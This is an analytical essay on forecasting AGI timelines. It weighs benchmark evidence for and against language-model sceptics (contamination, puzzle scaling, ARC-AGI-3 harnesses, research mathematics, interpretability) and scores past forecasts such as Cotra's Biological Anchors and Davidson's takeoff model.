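Even if the sceptics are right that language models will never become AGI, AGI may not be far away, because researchers may find another method. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates how long that might take with the duration rule he uses for trends, which gives a 25% chance of a new advance within a third of the time that has passed since the last one. The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the rule gives a 25% chance within about five years.

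The answer depends on how much of the current approach must be replaced. Alexander reports that LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not language models, and that Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. The table extends Alexander's calculation to a sceptic who thinks the field must go back further, to the multi-layer perceptron, an early form of neural network.

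| Last advance of the size needed | Age in 2026 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 2046 | 2085 |

Alexander adds that a new method would catch on faster than the Transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, mostly because developers had to scale up, and the data centres now exist. He also expects AI companies to try the alternatives as soon as scaling stalls, so progress would resume where language models stopped and continue at about the same rate.

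A sceptic has good answers to much of this. The rule estimates the time until some advance of a given size, which may not be the one AGI requires. It gives a 36% chance of another advance as large as the Transformer within five years, but if only half of such advances would supply what is missing, the chance falls to about 18%. AGI might also need two or three such advances. A method that learns mainly by acting in the physical world could gather experience only as fast as its robots can move, and existing data centres would not speed that up. If language models do stall, their past growth is weak evidence of how quickly a different method would improve, so Alexander's "same rate" is a guess.

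These answers justify a later and much wider forecast than an extrapolator would make, but not certainty that AGI is decades away. A sceptic who wants to defend that certainty has to explain what is missing, and why researchers with far more money and computing power than they had in 2017 will take decades to find it.

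## Testing those claims against experiments

Researchers have tested the sceptics' claims by giving models altered problems, unfamiliar games, open questions in mathematics and repeated practice at one task. Others have examined the networks' internal workings. Many of the results are hard to interpret, often because the answers may have been in a model's training data.

### Answers in the training data

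Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. The model can then score well by recalling answers and may do much worse on new problems of the same kind.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. It contains 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and automatic tests check its fix. The projects are public, so the original programmers' fixes are on the web, where AI companies collect training data. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. At least 59.4% of the 138 often-failed problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions.

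These two faults make each other worse. The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who had never seen the original fixes would lose some of those points despite writing good code, but a model that has memorised the fixes can reproduce the details the faulty tests require. Gains above about 84% may therefore reflect memorisation more than skill.

One way to check for contamination is to rebuild a benchmark from newer material. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the original benchmark and for a version OpenAI built from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026.

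| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The perfect score badly overstates Astra's success with a fresh vulnerability. Contamination may not explain the whole fall, because the newer vulnerabilities could also be harder to exploit. OpenAI gives no human scores for either version, so we can't tell how much further Astra's score fell than a human's would have. But Astra's lead over Sol is larger on the new version than on the old one, so better memory can't be the only reason it improved on Sol.

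### School mathematics with the details changed

In 2024, before reasoning models were common, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested for memorisation in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates, then changed the names and numbers to produce 50 versions of each. A pupil who knows how to solve the original should do about as well on the new versions.

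Most models did worse, but often only slightly, and GPT-4o lost 0.3 percentage points. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone typically moves a score by about three points, so the smaller falls are very weak evidence of a real decline.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect in a second experiment, where they added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, somebody picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by more than 65 points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model.

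Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. That is a fair reading of the kiwi error, but they didn't give the altered problems to people. Word problems nearly always use every number they mention, and children learn this too. In a well-known French study from around 1980, researchers told primary school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most pupils combined the numbers and gave an answer. So the kiwi result shows a weakness in the models of 2024, but it doesn't show that people lack the same weakness.

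### Puzzles that get longer

Some of the same researchers then tested reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles whose size they could control. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The models had to write out all the moves, and a simulator checked them.

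Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Its success rate dropped sharply at around seven or eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero, and the other reasoning models showed the same pattern. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

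Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted mostly by Claude Opus, made three objections:

- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can solve it, but the study had marked models wrong for failing.
- Models sometimes stopped on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short.
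- Models did well when they could answer with a program. Asked for code that prints the solution for 15 disks, several of them got it right in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted the first point and dropped the larger River Crossing puzzles, noting that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They rejected the explanation based on answer length because, at about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the models were failing at eight. They also refused to allow code, since they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself. A forecaster has less reason to exclude code, because an employer who needs the puzzle solved would accept a program that solves it.

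A sudden collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a small, constant chance of error at each step adds up over a long answer, as in LeCun's formula.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.5% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

A careful but imperfect worker would also seem to fail abruptly, so the shape of the curve doesn't show whether the model is reasoning.

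But a constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40, which implies an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, yet Claude almost always solved it. The models therefore made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles, even though every move follows the same simple rule. This is the most persuasive part of the study, and the objections about impossible puzzles don't affect it.

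Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so that the model never had to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely. In River Crossing, however, long solutions were not an obstacle in themselves, since the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat could hold four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

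Newer models have the same problem, at least up to early 2026. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again fell abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They take an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual decline as a sign of real reasoning. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which is also the one used for the table above, gives an abrupt collapse for anyone who makes occasional slips, and this undermines their interpretation. They also found that progress on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others, which is better evidence for the sceptics. The models they tested predate GPT-6 Astra, and they don't compare them with people.

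Project Euler, the website of mathematical programming puzzles, does have human times. In September 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that machines search for proofs less efficiently than people, so that their effort should grow faster as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt tested a version of this by fitting

machine effort = *a* × (human time)^*b*

to each model's results, with effort measured in tokens per correct answer. Gowers's proposal implies that *b* is greater than 1. It was below 1 for 20 of the 25 models with usable data. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that takes people ten times as long took the model only about 4.4 times as many tokens. The fit leaves out problems that a model usually failed, which is where bad scaling would be most obvious. Even so, a critic had made a clear prediction before anyone ran this test, and the results went mostly the other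 way.

### Puzzles with rules nobody has seen

The Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, whereas Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to avoid familiar material. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic concepts such as counting, symmetry and objects.

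Language models did very badly for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, though far larger and better trained, scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more inference compute. OpenAI had trained that version on part of the public practice set, which is allowed but gives the model experience with the format that a first-time human player lacks.

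Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has responded to rising scores with harder versions of its benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 uses more complicated grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

| Version | Released | Early score by a leading language model | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% |
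| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The Astra scores in the first two rows come from OpenAI. It took more than five years for a model to come close to mastering the first version of ARC-AGI, but only about a year for the second and about six months for the third. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 only weeks before Astra.

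### Why Astra has two scores

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the state of a task and carries out its choices. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. Between requests, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the earlier conversation when it gets too long.

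| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A model playing under the Standard harness is like a chess player who forgets the game after every move and has to rely on a notepad. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's memory intact, and with it Astra hardly needed extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

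Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. A better harness alone would not have taken Sol to Astra's level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that Sol's score tripled when it was given the same two memory features. Tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%.

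The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter lets a model remember what it did a minute ago, as people do. It is also closer to how customers would use the model, so its score is more relevant to forecasting what deployed systems can do.

ARC Prize also measured how much experience Astra needed. It had recorded how many actions people took on each level, using about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even once they could finish the games. This result answers Chollet's objection more directly than a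 high score would, since he cares about how quickly a system learns. But his definition also accounts for what the system knew beforehand, and Astra's training gave it vastly more knowledge than any player has. The comparison leaves out people who failed a level, which makes the human baseline more demanding.

In its notes, Astra also invented a compact notation for each game, recording positions, rules and planned moves almost like a computer program. When researchers let it run code, it wrote simulators and search programs for individual games and compared their predictions with what happened. As it played, Astra built something like the explicit symbols that Marcus thinks AI needs and the world model that LeCun thinks language models lack. The two critics could reply that notes and external programs are the additions they said neural networks would need, but a language model produced them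 without anyone designing a separate symbolic system.

ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true of work. A developer could also create thousands of similar games for training, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much Astra was trained this way. Still, the private games were new to Astra, and six months earlier the best models could hardly play such games.

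### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics provides an even stricter test of novelty, because a model can't memorise a proof that doesn't exist. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is a partial version of this test, using unpublished problems with answers that a program can check. The hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI had reported 97.6% for Astra and 83.0% for Sol. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

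The early scores were probably too low, because a model can't get credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and published a corrected edition in June 2026. OpenAI's results also call for some caution because the company paid for the benchmark's development and has had access to many of the problems, although Epoch withholds some. Neither point comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6%, especially since a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 87.8%.

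Because FrontierMath problems have known answers, Epoch AI also ran Astra on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two within a fixed budget. This is among the most informative results because Epoch also reported the failures. It shows that a language model can sometimes do new mathematics but usually can't at this budget. However, some of the hundreds of problems Erdős left remain open mainly because few people have worked on them.

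Claims that AI has solved Erdős problems need careful checking. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. In fact it had found existing solutions in papers that the maintainer of a list of open problems didn't know about, which is a useful kind of retrieval.

OpenAI has since made stronger claims, including two about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that limit to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to lower it to 186. It also credits Astra with improving a term in a result on unusually large gaps that had stood for over 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs for others to check, but its short account leaves unclear how much the mathematicians involved contributed.

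In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it has not made public, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These proofs are very reliable, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims. The other manuscripts depend on human review, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. They include work related to famous problems, such as a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of objects. Counting 722 discoveries would be premature until mathematicians have checked the manuscripts and judged which are interesting.

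Even if every proof is correct, we can't calculate a success rate from the number of manuscripts without knowing how many problems the model attempted. A model that solves 722 problems out of 1,000 is much more capable than one that solves 722 out of a million. The Erdős run is tiny by comparison, but we know how many problems it attempted.

These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat their training data. A sceptic can still say that the models recombine known techniques, but most mathematicians work that way too. The results are less relevant to jobs where no one can check an answer so definitively.

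### What researchers find inside the networks

Researchers can sometimes examine directly how a model arrives at its answers, which test scores can't show. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with a small network called Othello-GPT. They trained it to predict the next move in the board game Othello using only lists of moves, without the rules or a description of the board.

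Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. It kept doing so when the researchers removed about a quarter of possible games from its training data, so it had not simply memorised games. They then trained a simpler network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and the probe was right about 98% of the time. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This last step matters most, because it shows that Othello-GPT was using the information about the board to make its predictions.

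Like Othello-GPT, Bender and Koller's octopus learns only from sequences of symbols, and Othello-GPT shows that such a learner can reconstruct some of the situation those symbols describe. But Othello is very simple, and a list of moves completely determines the board, while ordinary text leaves out most of what people know about the world. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) also found that the network seems to work out the board from many separate local rules rather than a single procedure.

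Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers included roads that don't exist and couldn't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, although a person with a real map would have found a detour. A network can therefore seem to have a good model of the world until conditions change.

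Larger models contain both. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activates an internal representation of Texas, then uses it to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with the representation of California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model was reasoning in two steps, not recalling a stock phrase about Dallas.

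To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the results. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as in a school textbook. So it had learned a method that works for many sums, but its explanation imitated human text. Lindsey and colleagues could get a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we don't know how typical these mechanisms are.

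### Practice at an unfamiliar game

Some of the sceptics' best recent evidence comes from Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness, builds a deck of cards and tries to complete objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure and complex and involves little spatial reasoning. In its EBR-bench test, models play the opening part of the game repeatedly and can keep notes. Only the final attempts count, so a model can use the earlier ones to experiment.

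Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Over 30 attempts, scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, well below the score of an experienced player, who achieved 20 out of 21 objectives. Newer models did better than older ones, but only because they started with higher scores.

The models played carelessly and explored too little. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which shortens the time available. Random play causes 3.5 points of fatigue per round and expert play about 0.6, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1. They also kept choosing similar decks, although a good deck can double the achievable score. A strategy guide by an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, but a more detailed guide that Epoch wrote later helped more.

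The picture changed within three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning as

learning score = (best of two attempts after eight practice attempts) − (best of two attempts without practice)

In July, models' learning scores were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 completed the study. It reports that since Astra's release, frontier models' average scores have exceeded the median person's and occasionally matched the best player's.

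Astra's success came partly from exploiting one overpowered card, which gave it a perfect score in over half its attempts, according to an October update in Epoch AI's list of one researcher's work, *Benjamin Ou*. Epoch has since banned the card because it let players avoid the skills the test is meant to measure. However, the top human player had used it too, and earlier models had access to it without identifying how powerful it was. Astra's use of the card was therefore a real discovery, even if it made the benchmark less useful.

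Sceptics can still cite some of the results. Going from 10 attempts to 18 made little difference, and Epoch stopped running the longer version. An attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten attempts represent about a working week, and employees usually keep improving for much longer than that. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch, argued that models might do better with different tools because the setup restricted how well they could take notes and remember. Epoch accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most they could learn.

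### How to read the next result

New results appear every few weeks, and both sides will cite the ones that support their view. Four checks help readers judge how much weight to give a result.

1. Did the designers settle on the test before the model existed? If they chose it afterwards, they may have picked tasks they already knew it would fail or pass. But an old test with public answers is open to contamination, so the best arrangement is an old design with private or newly written questions.
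2. Could developers have trained for it? Targeted training doesn't make a score worthless, but the score then says less about other tasks.
3. Did people take the same test under similar conditions? Without human scores, nobody can tell whether a model's failure is unusual.
4. Did a sceptic name the test in advance? A success that sceptics had ruled out should change more minds than one they only explained away later.

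| Test | Designed before the models | Room for targeted training | Human comparison | Named in advance by a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GSM-Symbolic* | No | High | None | No |
| *The Illusion of Thinking* | No | High | None | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, for Astra | Yes | Some | About 500 people | Yes, by Chollet |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, for Astra | Yes | Some | None for this tier | No |
| Open Erdős problems | Yes | Low | Nobody had solved them | No |
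| EBR-bench, for Astra | Yes | Some | 13 people | No |

The two Apple studies do badly on all four checks, although sceptics have cited them more than almost any other evidence. ARC-AGI-3 does best, and its result went against the sceptics. It is weakest on training, because ARC Prize released a public preview with playable games in July 2025, eight months before the full launch. A forecaster could reduce that problem by using the first scores on each new benchmark, before developers have had time to adapt, although on ARC-AGI-3 those scores were close to zero.

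### Where the four claims stand

The claim that models cannot generalise beyond their training data has weakened the most. The results on ARC-AGI-3 and in mathematics now contradict its absolute form, but a weaker version is still consistent with the evidence. Models still seem to do much better on familiar material, as the two versions of ExploitBench suggest, and nobody has shown that the latest models can carry out long procedures as steadily as short ones.

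The claim that models cannot learn after training looked strong in July but looks weaker now. Models can improve slightly over the equivalent of a few days' practice, but further practice has added little. No experiment here has followed a system through months in one job, so the claim still stands for learning on that timescale, which matters most to employers.

Several faults that sceptics expected to persist have shrunk quickly from one generation of models to the next. This doesn't prove that scale fixed them, because developers changed the training methods, memory and tools at the same time. A sceptic can still argue that larger pre-training runs alone would not have been enough, and GPT-4o's poor score on the first ARC-AGI benchmark supports that view. But that view is of little help in forecasting, since developers will keep combining scale with the other methods.

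Experiments can't test the claim that models don't understand anything unless its supporters tie it to a task. The evidence from inside models does count against one common version of the claim, that a language model contains only associations between words. But it doesn't settle whether having a representation of Texas amounts to knowing what Texas is.

All these tests have clear rules or checkable answers. None covers the judgement, changing goals and missing information of ordinary employment, where Epoch AI found that even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of its standard for an employee. A sceptic who now limits the objection to such work has given up much of the original argument, but the experiments have not yet refuted the new one.

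## Scoring past forecasts from both sides

Both sides have made predictions that can now be checked, so a forecaster can compare how well their reasoning has worked so far. Extrapolators have the longer record because extending a trend line produces dates and numbers. Sceptics more often predict that something will never happen, which can't be confirmed at any date.

### What earns a score

A forecast earns a score only if it named a date and a result that outsiders can check, and the date has passed. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is

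Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A single bad score proves little, since one in ten of a good forecaster's 10% events should happen.

For quantities that grow exponentially, such as time horizons, the ratio between forecast and outcome matters more than the difference.

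A forecast that comes true for a different reason than the forecaster gave should get only partial credit. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that models would be much better at mathematics by 2025 because developers would build far larger ones. The models did improve, but largely through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so this success is a poor reason to trust the same person's next forecast based on model size.

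Long-range forecasters can make scoring easier by also predicting some earlier milestones. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%. The reviewer gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all but wishes it had also made intermediate predictions.

### Cotra's Biological Anchors

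In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when "transformative" AI would become affordable. People usually call it Bio Anchors, and it shaped most later forecasts based on compute. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes its core as a model with three factors:

1. the training compute that such a system would need with the algorithms of 2020
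2. the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement
3. the compute that a developer can afford, which depends on prices and budgets.

The forecast date is the point at which the affordable compute meets the falling requirement. Nobody knew the first factor, so Cotra estimated it from biology in several ways. Hadshar, who compared the model with other forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute, lists four kinds of anchor:

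- the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime
- the computing power of the brain, as a guide to how large a model must be
- the amount of information in the human genome
- all the computation that animals performed over the course of evolution.

The second anchor also depends on how far ahead the system has to plan. Training is fairly cheap if the system can learn from tasks that last seconds, but far more expensive if each lesson takes weeks or years. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. Her best-guess version gave about a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. Her overall median was also 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040.

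Critics found some of the anchors absurd, such as the estimate for evolution, which counted only nematode worms because all other animals added almost nothing to the total. But Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the odd anchors barely affected the forecast. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that assuming a brain-sized model that plans hours to days ahead gives almost the same dates by itself.

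He blames the growth rate instead. According to Epoch AI's data, physical compute for training grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and hardware prices but expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, rather than the 200% in Epoch's data.

If the requirement is a fixed number of orders of magnitude away, the time needed is

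years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and a further increase of around twelve orders of magnitude was needed. The table shows how long that increase takes at different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Davidson's original model | 30 | 2050 |
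| 3.6× | Astral Codex Ten's figure for what both models expected | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.8× | Davidson's rate with threefold efficiency gains | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7× | Epoch AI's data | 12 | 2032 |

The 3.6-fold rate may overstate what the older models assumed, because Alexander also uses that number for the growth of physical compute alone. The lower figure of 2.5 comes from *Takeoff speeds update*, a revision of Davidson's model. That figure happens to give Cotra's median, although she didn't assume a constant rate. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040, with spending eventually growing only as fast as the economy. With either starting rate, correcting efficiency alone removes most of the error.

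Cotra's median of 2050 has not been proved wrong, since that year is still 24 years away. It looks too late only compared with newer forecasts, which may themselves be mistaken. The model's estimate of how fast progress would be can now be scored. Its estimate of how much progress was needed, twelve orders of magnitude, remains a guess that nobody can score until someone builds the system.

### Where the low figure came from

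Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. A network matched AlexNet when its top five guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images.

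"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the compute per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, from 2012, and half the compute per pass, so it matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, or grown 1.7-fold a year.

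The result was sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted their weights during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

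Cotra then cut 1.7 to about 1.3. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, whereas nobody can directly reduce the compute needed to train a transformative system that doesn't exist. Such a system might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language. These were sensible reasons, but the same paper also contained reasons to raise the figure. Hernandez and Brown measured faster gains in Go, the video game Dota and machine translation, and suspected that new capabilities accounted for more of AI's progress than achieving old ones with less compute.

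Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019, and measured efficiency tends to grow faster on harder tasks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a later finding that, even for image classification, the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year.

If Cotra had kept the 1.7, the first row of the table would show 23 years instead of 30. The rest of the error came from relying on one easy benchmark. The full error compounds, so after ten years threefold annual growth gives about 4,300 times as much efficiency as 1.3-fold growth.

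### The report card on Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop, in which AI systems that can do part of the research speed up the development of the next ones. In his report, published by Open Philanthropy, he assumed that AGI would come from scaling up current methods rather than from a new paradigm. He estimated that effective compute would need to grow by four orders of magnitude between systems that could do 20% of the world's work, weighted by economic value, and systems that could do all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected this stage to take about three years.

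The original model put full automation around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update*, apparently the 2025 report card by John Crox that Alexander relies on, moves it to about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to Epoch's growth figures, but the update attributes only about half of it to them.

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
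| New estimate of what AI could already automate | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The second change is a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Since the model links each level of automation to an amount of effective compute, this cut the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The update calls this step "more debatable", and little data supports the 1% to 10% range it gives for the 2.5% estimate. The update's overall date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios: aggressive (2026), central (2027 or 2028) and conservative (2035).

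The update correctly predicted that leading companies' revenue would grow 3- to 10-fold in 2025. In its aggressive scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. In its central scenario, people would trust AI to produce strong first drafts of financial models by then, but the bankers who reviewed work by nine AI models in 2026 found none of it ready for a client.

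*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* accepted the feedback loop but offered five arguments for later dates. The growth of inputs since then is evidence against a late forecast overall, though it doesn't refute arguments about other parts of the model.

### How the critics of Bio Anchors did

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He didn't believe the brain comparisons were any evidence of how much compute AGI needs. He also expected researchers to find a new paradigm if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s, so he thought AGI would come before Cotra's median date, though he named no year.

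Newer forecasts have moved in Yudkowsky's direction, but the method he dismissed did better than he expected. Effective compute has been a useful measure of progress, and the error came from one bad input. Whether the new paradigm he predicted has arrived depends on how large a change counts as one. Alexander doesn't think reasoning models were a large enough change. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that these models raised capability without the increase in training compute that Cotra's model tracked. Yudkowsky deserves credit for getting the direction right, and perhaps half credit for his reason.

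Nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, argued that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law turned out not to be the problem. But he also warned readers to treat the results with more caution because the evidence behind the estimate of algorithmic progress was weak. That estimate turned out to be the model's least accurate, although he didn't say whether it was too high or too low.

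Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, did best. He thought efficiency would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and he objected that her model used single values for important growth rates instead of distributions. Part of his advantage came from having two more years of data, but his objection to single values did not depend on that. If Cotra had given equal weight to efficiency gains of 1.3-fold and threefold a year, the simplified calculation in the first table would have put half the probability around 2050 and half around 2036. Her actual model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the medians now common among forecasters.

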